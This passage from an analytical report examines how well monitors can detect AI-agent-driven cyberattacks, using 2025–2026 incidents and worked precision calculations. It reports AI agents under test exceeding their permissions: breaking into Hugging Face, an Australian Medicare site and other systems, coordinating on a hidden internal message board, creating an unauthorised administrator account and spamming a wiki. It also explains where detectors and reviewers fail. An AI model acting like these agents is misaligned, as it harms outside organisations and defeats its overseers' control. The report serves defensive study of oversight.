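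Scans can identify ARTEX very reliably because they look for a distinctive control page instead of small differences in behaviour. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) explains that every version of ARTEX has the same icon on its control page, even versions that other developers have renamed. Researchers used the icon to find 8,427 addresses between June and late November. More than 7,500 of them first appeared after the developer withdrew the code in October. The median control page stayed reachable for only eight days, so a list of addresses soon goes out of date. The scans also miss any copy whose control page is not exposed to the internet.

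Shadowserver also checked the addresses it had identified as running exposed frameworks against traffic to its honeypots. Between 9 and 23 November, more than 80 of them produced over 10,000 honeypot events, an average of about 125 per address, or eight or nine a day.

Dividing 80 by 4,200 gives about 2%, but this is not the share of frameworks that were attacking, because the 4,200 were counted on one day and the 80 over two weeks in which many addresses came and went. The honeypots also cover only a small part of the internet. Shadowserver's *Media Coverage* page notes that the findings do not show that all 4,200 copies were attacking, and they also do not show that the others were inactive. The frameworks may not have sent all 10,000 events, because a server can run several programs at the same address.

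These figures are evidence that AI attack tools are in use, but they are weaker evidence of how common AI-driven attacks are. Estimating a base rate would require the total number of honeypot events in the same two weeks, and the result would apply only to honeypots.

#### The same tool with and without permission

Identifying a framework does not establish what its operator intends. Shadowserver notes that some of these programs may be built for authorised tests, in which a company pays specialists to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. According to The Hacker News, many of the ARTEX control pages belong to researchers and red teams. CyberStrikeAI, another framework in Shadowserver's scans, was a tool for testing defences, but attackers also used it, and its publisher, ThreatBook, then discontinued the open-source version (The Hacker News, *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version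 of CyberStrikeAI*, 2026). Independent copies remain available.

An authorised test is supposed to resemble an attack, so a better model of the traffic may not help to distinguish the two. Such tests caused many of the benign triggers at NCSA. An analyst can identify them only with information from outside the traffic, such as whether the organisation commissioned a test, which addresses it would come from and on which dates. This information is less useful to Shadowserver or an internet provider, because neither has a list of all the tests that organisations have commissioned.

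Evidence from Anthropic, a model developer, also suggests that the choice of tool is a weak guide to danger. Its *Frontier Red Team* page reports that, among people who used its models for cyberattacks, the platform they used had no bearing on how risky their actions were. The highest-risk users stood out by the techniques they asked the model for. A network defender sees only the resulting traffic, not the requests that the developer can read.

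Anthropic expects this to change as more attackers ask for the same techniques. It thinks the main difference will then be the harness, the software that attackers build around a model to link the stages of an attack. If so, identifying the harness could become more useful as evidence of danger, but only if dangerous attackers use different harnesses from everyone else. They may not, because free frameworks are popular with both testers and attackers.

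### Harmless agents as false positives

The number of harmless AI agents on the web depends heavily on what counts as one. Packer measured 9.8 million visitors over 30 days and classified 0.2% as agents that browse and act for a person and 44% as other kinds of bot. Excluding those other bots, about one visitor in 300 was an agent. Packer sells bot and agent detection, which could be a reason to exaggerate their numbers, so its low figure is more credible than a high one would have been.

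Benjamin (2026), in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*, reports a figure from the data company 51Degrees that is 65 times as high. Both figures can be correct, because the 13% measures traffic instead of visitors and covers all AI bots, including those that harvest pages. The lower figure is more relevant to detecting agents that act, and the higher one to detectors that react to any AI-related automation.

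Agent traffic also rose 41.5% in the third quarter of 2026, according to DataDome, which sells bot protection (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*). Most of it looks like shopping and searching. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) cites HUMAN Security figures for October, when 85% of agent requests went to product and search pages and 89% came from agents made by Meta or OpenAI.

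Harmless agents limit what even a perfect agent detector can contribute. Let $a$ be the share of attacks that AI agents carry out and $h$ the share of harmless visitors that are AI agents. If the detector recognises every agent and never mistakes a person for one, its detection rate for attacks is $a$ and its false positive rate is $h$. The likelihood ratio is therefore

$$\frac{T}{F} = \frac{a}{h} \le \frac{1}{h}$$

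The table assumes the most favourable case, in which agents carry out every attack, and uses Axelsson's base rate of one attack in 50,000 events for comparison:

| Harmless visitors that are agents | Largest likelihood ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 500 | 1% |
| 0.8% | 125 | 0.25% |
| 5% | 20 | 0.04% |

The first row uses Packer's figure. The second shows roughly what that figure would be after a year of growth at DataDome's quarterly rate if other traffic stayed the same. The detector is the same in both rows, and its alarms are less informative in the second only because more harmless visitors use agents.

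All of these measurements come from public websites. AI agents' share of traffic could be much higher inside a company whose staff use them for programming or office work, or close to zero on a network that controls factory machinery. Any sign of an agent would be strong evidence of a problem on the factory network, but could be nearly useless as evidence at the company.

Growth in AI traffic also changes what a detector should treat as normal. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that AI requests to login pages rose eightfold in six months. A detector trained before the increase might flag many of these requests as anomalies. Retraining would reduce the false alarms, but the retrained detector might also miss a hostile agent that tries to log in. Automated logins used to be a fairly good sign of password guessing, but they become a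 weaker one as more people let agents sign in for them.

A single session can also combine a person and an AI agent. *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, by Lee and Elmore of Cloudflare, describes a shopper who browses a store and then hands the checkout to an assistant. It recommends judging what a visitor does throughout a session instead of checking once whether the visitor is human. Cloudflare's system made 206 million such evaluations in one 24-hour period. If nearly all of that activity was legitimate, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 200,000 false positives a day.

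A website could avoid some false positives if agents identified themselves. ChatGPT Agent already signs its requests, and Cloudflare keeps a directory of bots and agents that declare themselves honestly. Suppose every agent from Meta and OpenAI signed its requests and a website exempted them from its agent alarm. If their share of visitors matched their 89% share of requests, the harmless agents that could still cause false positives would fall from 0.2% of visitors to about 0.02%. The largest possible likelihood ratio would rise to about 4,500, and precision in the example above would rise from 1% to about 8%. But the website would need another way to catch attackers who misuse or hijack an exempted agent.

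Attackers have no such reason to identify their agents. They may change their agents' behaviour or avoid decoys, which lowers the detection rate $T$ without reducing the number of harmless visitors that set off the alarm. If this halved $T$, the likelihood ratio would also halve.

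## How the AI-driven incidents of 2025 and 2026 were discovered

Most of the known AI-driven incidents of 2025 and 2026 were discovered without a network alarm. The evidence was in a model developer's own records, on a wiki, or in a public archive of web requests. In the best-documented case, a network alarm went off, but the company took three weeks to realise that its agents had broken into another firm.

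The table covers the cases where at least some steps are known. Delays run from the first known trace, which people often identified only later. Dashes mark missing information.

| Case | First known trace | Signal that drew attention | Who noticed | Delay | Network alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude | – | Suspicious use of the model, September 2025 | Anthropic | – | – |
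| OpenAI's agents on its own research network | 20 April 2026 | Port sweep (27 June), outage (4 July), unusual identity requests (19 July) | OpenAI | 68 days to the first alert, 90 to the decisive one | Yes, on 27 June |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 9 July 2026, in production systems from 11 July | Several security signals in combination | Hugging Face | About two days at most from entry | An anomaly alarm drawing on security records |
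| German wiki | 24 May 2026 | Spam pages | A moderator | 9 days | None known |
| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June 2026 | Review of old model runs | OpenAI | Up to 54 days, and 84 before the agency knew | None known |
| Requests through urlquery.net | 6 March 2026, perhaps November 2025 | Search of public records | Transluce | About 200 days to publication | None known |
| UK government tests | 25 July 2026 | – | AI Security Institute | 11 days at most | – |

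Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its Claude models in mid-September 2025 and disclosed the espionage campaign in November. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had targeted about thirty organisations and got into a few of them.

### Alarms at OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report traces the first sign to 20 April, when an agent wrote a file to an internal server meant for software packages. By mid-May, agents were leaving each other messages there. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. Six weeks later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or grasp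 its significance.

On 27 June, a network monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic search for services that respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

The alarm was correct and the investigation found the right cause, but the decision afterwards was wrong. The responders may have thought the alert had a benign trigger because hacking exercises are supposed to involve scanning, though this is a guess. Authorised tests cause the same difficulty elsewhere.

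Late on 4 July the server failed under the agents' sustained activity, and an alert the next day led responders to an unauthorised administrator account. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents regained internet access on 8 July.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, analysed the following days. They identified 1,200 agents that had sent a total of 70,000 messages on the board, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The next alert in OpenAI's timeline came only on 19 July. The agents exchanged messages through a server they had permission to use, so their connections to it may not have looked unusual.

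The alert on 19 July flagged unusual requests to the system that manages accounts and permissions, so it came from identity records rather than traffic patterns. Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later. They did not connect the activity with Hugging Face, which had disclosed a break-in three days earlier, although OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Responders made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's server. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response.

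Hugging Face noticed its break-in much sooner. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its anomaly-detection pipeline, which uses a language model to sort alerts, flagged the break-in by correlating several signals. This is the clearest success for anomaly detection among the known cases. The company also recognised that an autonomous agent system was behind the attack, though on 16 July it did not yet know which model was involved.

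It is less clear how quickly anyone acted on the alarm. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* relays the company's later timeline, in which the agents entered production systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If both are right, the detector fired on or very near the first day, a Saturday, and most of the delay came afterwards. This fits with Hugging Face's later change to its alerting, so that a serious signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

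The attack was also very noisy. Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions over about four and a half days. A detector that saw them all and had a 0.1% chance of flagging each one would be expected to fire about 18 times. If an intruder made only 20 requests, the same detector would have about a 2% chance of firing at all, assuming the requests were independent. Hugging Face's success is therefore weak evidence that its pipeline would catch a quieter agent, and one detected attack cannot establish the pipeline's precision.

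### Discoveries without a network alarm

Several other incidents happened during safety tests. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four in which Claude models broke into real outside systems after a misconfiguration left the tests connected to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Meta and Google both confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems.

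The UK government's AI Security Institute had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's report of 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 evaluation attempts. No attack on real people or organisations succeeded. Defenders rarely have a denominator like the 122 attempts for attacks on their own networks. If each instance came from a different attempt, the rate was 16%, but the models had their safety filters turned off and were working on two hacking challenges, so this figure doesn't indicate the rate in ordinary traffic.

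According to Willison's timeline, agents began spamming DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers, with lists of links on 24 May 2026. A moderator noticed and began cleaning up on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, then stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had shut them down. They were briefly active again on 1 and 2 July.

The moderator took nine days to notice that something was wrong, but the public explanation took more than three months. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) dates that explanation to a Reuters report in early September, which described thousands of agents using the wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Volunteers then kept finding more sites where agents had gathered. Like a honeypot, a dormant wiki has so few users that almost any burst of edits is suspicious. On a busy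 site, the first link lists might have passed as ordinary spam for much longer.

#### The Australian government sites

An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website for health spending figures, in the early hours of 19 June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent had been researching medical spending for OpenAI, and it retrieved both public and non-public data.

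OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. The team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, at 2:42 am on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's security staff first saw it the following afternoon, during a daily check. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

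The agency learned of the break-in from the agent's developer, 84 days after it happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it (Reuters, *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website*, 2026).

The break-in appears to have been limited. ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The agent did access aggregate statistics and internal file names, among other information. Albanese said the agent had also written files to the server, and OpenAI mentioned a small test file in its email. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and its handling of the response.

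### Transluce's search of old records

On 23 September, the day Albanese announced the Medicare breach, the research organisation Transluce published evidence of earlier activity. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of the records of a security service that scans web addresses for its users and keeps public reports of many of the scans. The search found about 30,000 scans from between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from AI agents. Most of the agents seemed to be looking up data to answer research questions.

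Nobody had labelled these scans, so Cable and colleagues had to infer who made them. They started from the wiki agents, which OpenAI has publicly confirmed were its own, and looked for scans with the same targets, tactics and timing. From mid-April, thousands of scans used one distinctive technique and targeted many of the same data sources as the wiki agents. The scans and the wiki activity collapsed on the same day.

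The timing is probably the strongest of these links. Agents from two developers might look for the same public statistics if both developers used similar test questions, and they might arrive at similar tactics, but their stopping on the same day is much harder to explain if they were unrelated. However, OpenAI's confirmation covers only the wiki agents, and extending it to any particular scan is an inference.

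On 6 March, someone or something repeatedly tried to retrieve Thai drug-enforcement statistics, switching to a more elaborate method each time one failed. The last method was the technique that appears in thousands of scans from April onwards, so Cable and colleagues treat 6 March as the start of the firmer evidence, about two months before the earliest agent incident that others had already reported.

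For November 2025, Cable and colleagues have only bursts of requests for Thai government data and historical theme-park statistics. These requests went to some of the same sources as the later activity but were less sophisticated, and Cable and colleagues are less confident that the same agents made them. A person with a simple script could produce a similar burst. They suggest that the agents may have learned to use the service in more ambitious ways over successive training runs, and say that the evidence is consistent with this but does not prove it.

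#### Three attempted break-ins

The scans included attempts to break into three providers of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25 and 26 May, the statistics website Data USA on 28 May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. Cable and colleagues link the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute directly to the wiki agents, but not those on the New Mexico library. In all three cases, the agents made only a few attempts, after ordinary ways of getting the data had failed.

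None of the three attempts appears to have succeeded. Cable and colleagues caution that the public records are incomplete and that they cannot rule out a successful attempt through a private scan or a route that did not involve urlquery.net.

This finding does not contradict Albanese's statement, because the successful break-in he announced was at the Medicare website, which belongs to a different agency. He also said three other government websites "may be impacted", without confirming that the agent had entered them. Cable and colleagues think their Australian case probably overlaps with the events he described, though the dates do not match exactly. Information Age reports that the agent tried the institute first and moved on to Medicare early on 19 June, but the attempts on the institute in the urlquery.net records came a day or two later. If both accounts are right, either the agents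 kept trying the institute after the Medicare breach or more than one group of agents was involved.

Transluce carefully searched tens of thousands of scans and found three attempts, but it missed the Medicare breach, the one confirmed break-in at an Australian government site. The breach most likely left no recognisable trace in that archive. Finding no successful attack in these records is therefore weak evidence that none took place.

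### Why hindsight is easier than early warning

Transluce's search shows that traces of agent activity were in public records more than six months before anyone reported them, but it does not show that a detector could have raised a useful alarm in March.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the scanning service handles 100,000 ordinary scans a day, and on 6 March it also receives one from an agent. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary scans would raise about 100 false alarms that day and at most one true alarm. In September, researchers who have studied the wiki know which websites to look for. If one ordinary scan in 10,000 involves those sites, their search returns only ten ordinary scans for each day searched. For a day in June with 1,000 agent scans, about 99% of the results would be correct. For 6 March, the same search would return ten ordinary scans and one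 agent scan, so about 9% of the results would be correct.

With hindsight, analysts have a narrow description of what to look for, which lowers the false positive rate, and can search the weeks when the activity was common, which raises the base rate. Even so, the scan from 6 March stands out only because thousands of later ones resembled it. An analyst who saw it that day would have found an odd request for Thai drug statistics and nothing to connect it to.

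A researcher studying past activity can also publish a result and say it is uncertain, as Cable and colleagues did with the November scans, but a security team that gets an alarm has to decide whether to shut something down. In June, OpenAI's responders knew a good deal about what the agents were doing and still let them continue.

Developers have better records than outsiders, but they face the same base-rate problem when they review those records. If a review wrongly flags one harmless run in a million, a billion harmless runs produce 1,000 false alarms. A team can check that many in several weeks, but the results come too late to serve as a warning.

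OpenAI has also tested its auto-review system, a safeguard that uses a second model to check risky actions before an agent carries them out, on recorded runs from the Hugging Face attack. In these preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. This is encouraging evidence about its detection rate. However, the runs were already known to include dangerous actions, so the results do not show how many harmless actions the system would flag across all of OpenAI's research.

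Retrospective searches can still improve future alarms, because a pattern researchers describe can become a detection signature. Transluce found similar activity as recently as 16 September, which a rule based on the earlier scans might have caught.

### How many cases are known

By a rough count, there are fifteen known cases. Nine involved confirmed access to somebody else's systems: the espionage campaign, Hugging Face, Medicare, Anthropic's four test incidents, and one each at Meta and Google. In four more, agents tried to gain access and apparently failed: the three data providers that Transluce identified and the UK government's tests. The last two are the activity on the German wiki and an incident at the software package library RubyGems, which Transluce dates from 5 May to 18 June.

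The total depends on what is counted, as it does for any detector. It falls to thirteen if the wiki, Data USA and the Australian institute are treated as one campaign, since the same group of agents seems to have been behind all three. Counting each organisation that agents entered would raise it, because the espionage campaign and the Google case each had several victims.

Whatever the unit, the list contains only incidents that somebody discovered and made public. If the chance of this happening to any one incident is $d$, and $K$ incidents are known, then the true number is roughly

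$$N \approx \frac{K}{d}$$

Fifteen known cases would mean about 30 incidents in total if half come to light, and about 300 if one in twenty does. The list doesn't show what fraction $d$ of incidents come to light, so it gives only a minimum for the number of incidents and therefore for the base rate.

Some kinds of incident are also much more likely to be discovered than others. Most of the known cases involve agents that a developer or a government institute was training or testing, and these organisations can search their own records afterwards. Nobody holds equivalent records for an attacker who runs a freely downloadable model on a private computer. The espionage campaign is the only listed case that clearly began with people who intended an attack, and it was discovered because they used a commercial model whose developer was monitoring its use. The list also excludes the traffic that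 Shadowserver's honeypots received from addresses running AI attack frameworks, so deliberate attacks are probably much more common than these cases suggest.

The disclosure dates are also misleading. Most fall between July and September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack had prompted developers and volunteers to search for similar cases. Some of the activity they found dates back to the spring. The cluster of disclosures in those months may reflect more searching as well as more incidents.

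Giving outside investigators access to developers' records could produce a better estimate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal to let investigators run classifiers over training data and count how often similar incidents occurred. For a single developer, this could provide both the number of incidents and the number of runs in which they might have happened. It would not cover attackers who use other models, and the classifiers would also produce false positives.

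## What precision an early-warning system could reach

Nobody appears to have published a measured precision for a system that gives early warning of dangerous campaigns run by AI agents. The known incidents are not enough to calculate one, because they give only a minimum number of campaigns. Any estimate has to start from assumptions, although several of them can be compared with existing measurements.

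### A worked example

Suppose a monitor sees 1,000,000 sources a day and judges each source address once a day, so that its unit of analysis is a source-day. Once a month, on average, a dangerous campaign uses ten of these sources for three days. The base rate is then

$$\pi = \frac{10 \times 3}{1{,}000{,}000 \times 30} = 0.000001$$

An anomaly detector catches half of the hostile source-days ($T = 0.5$) and wrongly flags one harmless source-day in 10,000 ($F = 0.0001$). It raises 15 correct alarms and 3,000 false ones a month, or 100 false alarms a day, so its precision is 0.5%.

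A second check then examines every alarm. It passes 80% of the correct alarms and 1% of the false ones, and its errors are independent of the detector's. That leaves 12 correct alarms and 30 false ones a month, a precision of 29%.

All of these inputs are assumptions. Here are the closest measurements:

| Assumption | Closest measurement |
|---|---|
| One campaign a month | Fifteen known cases worldwide in about a year, most of them involving agents in training or testing |
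| Each lasts three days | One or two days for the attempts on three data providers, about four and a half for the Hugging Face attack |
| Detector catches 50% | Between 4.6% and 76% of unfamiliar attack flows in one benchmark, at a false positive rate of 1% |
| Detector flags 1 harmless source-day in 10,000 | 1.8 in 10,000 harmless user-days for the ensemble at ING |
| Second check has a likelihood ratio of 80 | About 85 for AIDA, the triage system built from language models |
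| Independent errors | None |

One campaign a month is probably too high a rate for a single organisation's network, since the known cases were spread across the world. The false positive rate is also better than the best one measured on a similar unit. But many deliberate attacks never become public, and a monitor at a large internet provider might see more than one a month.

### Counting campaigns instead of alarms

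All 12 correct alarms in the example come from the same campaign, while the 30 false ones may have 30 separate causes. If so, analysts open 31 investigations a month and find an attack in one of them, so precision per case is about 3%. Precision per alarm is 29%, but the per-case figure is the better guide to the workload.

False alarms can cluster too. If all 30 came from ten misconfigured sources, one case in 11 would be real.

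The calculation by case also assumes that the monitor detects every campaign. Each hostile source-day has a 40% chance of passing both stages. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that none of the 30 source-days passes is $0.6^{30}$, or about two in ten million. But ten sources running the same agent will probably behave alike. In the extreme case where all 30 source-days pass or fail together, the monitor misses 60% of campaigns, and only one case in 76 is real.

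### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time. It treats every false alarm as a separate case and assumes independent detections.

| Change | Correct alarms a month | False alarms a month | Precision by alarm | Real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 30 | 29% | 1 in 31 |
| One campaign a year | 1 | 30 | 3% | 1 in 361 |
| Campaign uses 1 source | 1.2 | 30 | 4% | 1 in 39 |
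| Campaign uses 100 sources | 120 | 30 | 80% | 1 in 31 |
| Detector catches 10% | 2.4 | 30 | 7% | 1 in 34 |
| Detector catches 100% | 24 | 30 | 44% | 1 in 31 |
| Detector flags 1 harmless source-day in 1,000 | 12 | 300 | 4% | 1 in 301 |
| Detector flags 1 in 100,000 | 12 | 3 | 80% | 1 in 4 |
| Second check passes 5% of false alarms | 12 | 150 | 7% | 1 in 151 |
| Ten million sources, same campaigns | 12 | 300 | 4% | 1 in 301 |

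When a campaign has 100 sources, precision counted by alarm rises to 80%, but analysts still open 30 harmless cases for each real one. The detection rate matters little when results are counted by case, because even a detector that catches only 10% of hostile source-days has 30 chances to detect each campaign and finds 92% of campaigns if those chances are independent.

The row for the second check is the most worrying. A reviewer who sees the same traffic as the detector may find it odd for the same reason, and so pass more false alarms. If the reviewer passes 5% of them instead of 1%, precision falls from 29% to 7%.

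The last row shows that a wider view can make precision worse. Pollanen gives the largest population that a screening system can cover at a chosen precision $p$ when the number of real targets, $r$, stays the same:

$$n \le \frac{(1-p)\,r\,T}{p\,F}$$

If one hostile source appears a day on average and the two stages have combined rates of $T = 0.4$ and $F = 0.000001$, the system can monitor at most 400,000 sources a day to reach a precision of 50%, and about 44,000 to reach 90%. Covering more of the internet helps only if the extra traffic contains a proportionate number of campaigns.

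### Requiring several linked sources

A campaign that uses ten sources leaves a pattern across them that no single source shows. Suppose the million sources fall into 10,000 groups of 100, and the sources in each group share a hosting provider and run similar software. The monitor drops the second check and raises an alarm only when the detector flags at least three sources in one group on the same day.

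A harmless group has 0.01 false alarms a day on average. The probability of three or more in a day is about $0.01^3/6$, or one in six million. Over 10,000 groups and 30 days, this gives about 0.05 false group alarms a month, or one every 20 months. If all ten hostile sources are in the same group, the detector flags at least three of them on 95% of days. About 95% of the group alarms would then be real, compared with 3% of cases under the two-stage system.

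This result holds only if harmless sources set off the detector independently. Suppose a company releases a popular new agent and 20,000 sources adopt it in one day, 50 in each of 400 groups. The agent's traffic is new to the detector, which flags 10% of these sources. Ordinary false alarms rise from 100 a day to about 2,100. About 89% of the affected groups now have at least three flagged sources, so a monitor that used to raise one false group alarm in 20 months raises about 355 in a day. If there is one real campaign that month, the precision of group alarms falls from 95% to 0.3%.

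An analyst who recognises the product can dismiss all 355 alarms together, but an attacker who uses the same product would then be exempt too. The linking rule also fails against an attacker who rents ten sources from ten different providers.

Pollanen points out that an event affecting many harmless people at once produces more false alerts than a calculation that treats people as independent would predict. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of software that looks for unapproved AI agents on company computers, gives a small real example. One version of its detector flagged an ordinary developer tool as a probable agent because the program carried a setting that can hold the address of a language model. If a developer applied that setting to a whole user account, every command interpreter on the machine would look like an agent. The designers found the fault, and their improved detector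 flagged none of eight harmless workloads, although with so small a sample the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 31%.

Seismologists have long experience of linking detections. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions. According to *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (2021), its data centre accepts a seismic event only if at least three stations detected it, but unrelated false detections can still combine into a false event. As a rough illustration, if three stations each record one false detection a minute, and a match has to fall within two seconds of the predicted time, chance will produce about six false triple matches a day for each location the software tests. Requiring a fourth station reduces that to about three a week.

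Stations that recorded nothing are also useful. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026) says that the automatic process considers only stations that detected the event, while human analysts also ask which other stations should have detected it. If a nearby station detected nothing, the event is probably false. A network monitor could apply the same test. A campaign that broke into a server should have left entries in that server's logs, so an empty log counts against the alarm, provided the logs are complete and the intruder could not edit them.

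### Known tools, known behaviour and new behaviour

The worked example is most realistic for behaviour that defenders have already described, such as a port sweep followed by unusual requests for credentials. Detecting a known tool is easier, and detecting wholly novel behaviour is much harder. The next table shows the assumed rates after both stages, with one campaign a month in every row.

| Target | $T$ | $F$ | Correct alarms a month | False alarms a month | Precision by alarm | Real cases |
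|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known tool | 0.8 | 1 in 10 million | 24 | 3 | 89% | 1 in 4 |
| Known behaviour | 0.4 | 1 in 1 million | 12 | 30 | 29% | 1 in 31 |
| Wholly novel behaviour | 0.025 | 5 in 1 million | 0.75 | 150 | 0.5% | About 1 in 280 |

For known tools, the monitor checks its sources against a daily list of servers running AI attack frameworks, like the one Shadowserver compiles. The scans identify these programs reliably, so most false alarms would come from authorised tests and from addresses that have been reassigned. Nobody has measured how often these false alarms occur, so the rate of one in 10 million is a guess. The detection rate applies only to campaigns that run a listed tool from an exposed server. If one campaign in ten does so, one flagged case in 31 would be real, which is no better than for known behaviour.

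The number of exposed copies of known tools can also change quickly. Shadowserver saw copies of one framework, PentestCode, triple to more than 600 on a single day in November 2026, while copies of another, PentAGI, fell from over 400 to below 200 within a week. If testers caused the PentestCode jump, false alarms about that tool could triple overnight without any change in the number of attacks.

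Checks for known behaviour can also catch a new kind of attacker if it uses old techniques. In May 2026, agents that nobody had yet publicly described tried to break into the University of New Mexico's library. Cable and colleagues found the attempts in the urlquery.net records. They included SQL injection, which smuggles commands into a database query, and path traversal, which tries to reach forbidden folders, and signatures for both have existed for decades. A second check could also use a decoy to identify the model, which Pasquini and colleagues did with about 90% accuracy among 15 known candidates. Identifying the model would not establish whether its operator had permission.

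For wholly novel behaviour, the monitor's only evidence is that the traffic is unusual. The table assumes that the detector catches 5% of hostile source-days at a false positive rate of one in 10,000. In the benchmark with missing attack families, an autoencoder caught 4.6% of unfamiliar flows at a false positive rate a hundred times higher. The 5% figure is therefore optimistic for that kind of detector, although a whole day's traffic provides more evidence than a single flow. The second check is also weaker, because the reviewer has no description to compare the alarm with. It passes half of the correct alarms and 5% of the false ones. If only one campaign in ten is wholly novel, about one case in 2,800 is real.

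The estimate is for a campaign whose sources look only slightly more unusual than the rest. A noisier campaign, like the Hugging Face one, would be easier to find.

*Detecting Shadow AI* observes that a system covers more cases when any one of several kinds of evidence can raise an alarm, and that confidence is higher when several kinds agree. A monitor needs all three searches for coverage, but it should not put their alarms in one queue. The search for novel behaviour would produce 150 of the 183 false alarms a month, which would make it hard to find the 27 alarms about known tools (24 correct and three false) that need a response within minutes.

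### The limit set by rarity

Some events are so rare that even a perfect detection rate cannot produce good precision. If real events occur $\lambda$ times a year and the system raises $\phi$ false alarms a year, precision by case is at most

$$p \le \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \phi}$$

If an event happens once in ten years and a system raises one false alarm a year, its precision can be at most $0.1/1.1$, or 9%. One false alarm a year is a very good record for a monitor of a million sources, since it means one error in 365 million source-days. Operators could still easily lose faith in the system, because there is a 39% chance that the first ten alarms would all be false.

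Reaching 50% precision would require no more than one false alarm in ten years. By the rule of three, the operators would have to run the system for 30 years without a false alarm to confirm that rate in advance with 95% confidence, and by then the network would be very different. They could get more data by replaying old traffic, but it would come from networks and software that no longer exist.

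A system can get around this limit by looking for more common events. If ten minor incidents, such as test agents reaching the internet without permission, happen for every disaster, a system that looks for all of them could reach about 50% precision while still raising one false alarm a year. Most of its correct alarms would be for incidents that would never have become disasters, but these may still be worth knowing about because somebody can fix the weakness that allowed them.

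### Nuclear-test monitoring and disease surveillance

Other warning systems have dealt with rare events for decades. Ali and Alamneh report in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes* that CTBTO's analysts confirmed 815,005 events between 2000 and 2024. Six were nuclear tests that North Korea declared, and the network detected all six (CTBTO, 2026). That is a base rate of about seven in a million, roughly seven times the rate in the worked example.

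This system also works in two stages. CTBTO explains that software automatically lists possible events, then analysts review every one, discarding those that are not real and correcting the rest. In the past, analysts have discarded more than half of the listed events. The software also misses real events. Ali and Alamneh report that analysts added 17% to 21% of the events in the final bulletin after searching the recordings themselves.

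The data centre then tries to rule out a nuclear cause. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham's *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB* gives the current results for the 34,000 to 39,000 events in a typical year. The automatic screening attributes 32% to natural or other non-nuclear causes. It does not consider the 35% with a magnitude below 3.5, and lacks enough data on another 19%. It assesses the remaining 14%, roughly 5,000 events a year, but does not rule out a nuclear cause. Declared tests have occurred about once every four years, so about one in 20,000 of these events would be a test.

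The other events are not false alarms, because nobody claims they are explosions. Governments can study whichever events concern them, and they seem to prefer doing this themselves, since the full bulletin has 117 subscriptions and the screened version has 15.

The network has a good record because its evidence is strong. An explosion equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT or more shakes the ground at many stations in ways that seismologists understand well, so the likelihood ratio can be very large. AI-driven traffic has no comparable physical signature. Below 500 tonnes, nuclear monitoring has the same difficulty as computer network monitoring. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) applied a more sensitive method to three days of recordings from the region around China's Lop Nor test site. The method found 30 possible events, while the official bulletin had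 one. Most occurred during the day and probably came from mines and other industry, and all 30 still need an analyst's review. Even if one were a hidden explosion, the other 29 would be false alarms.

#### Searching for outbreaks

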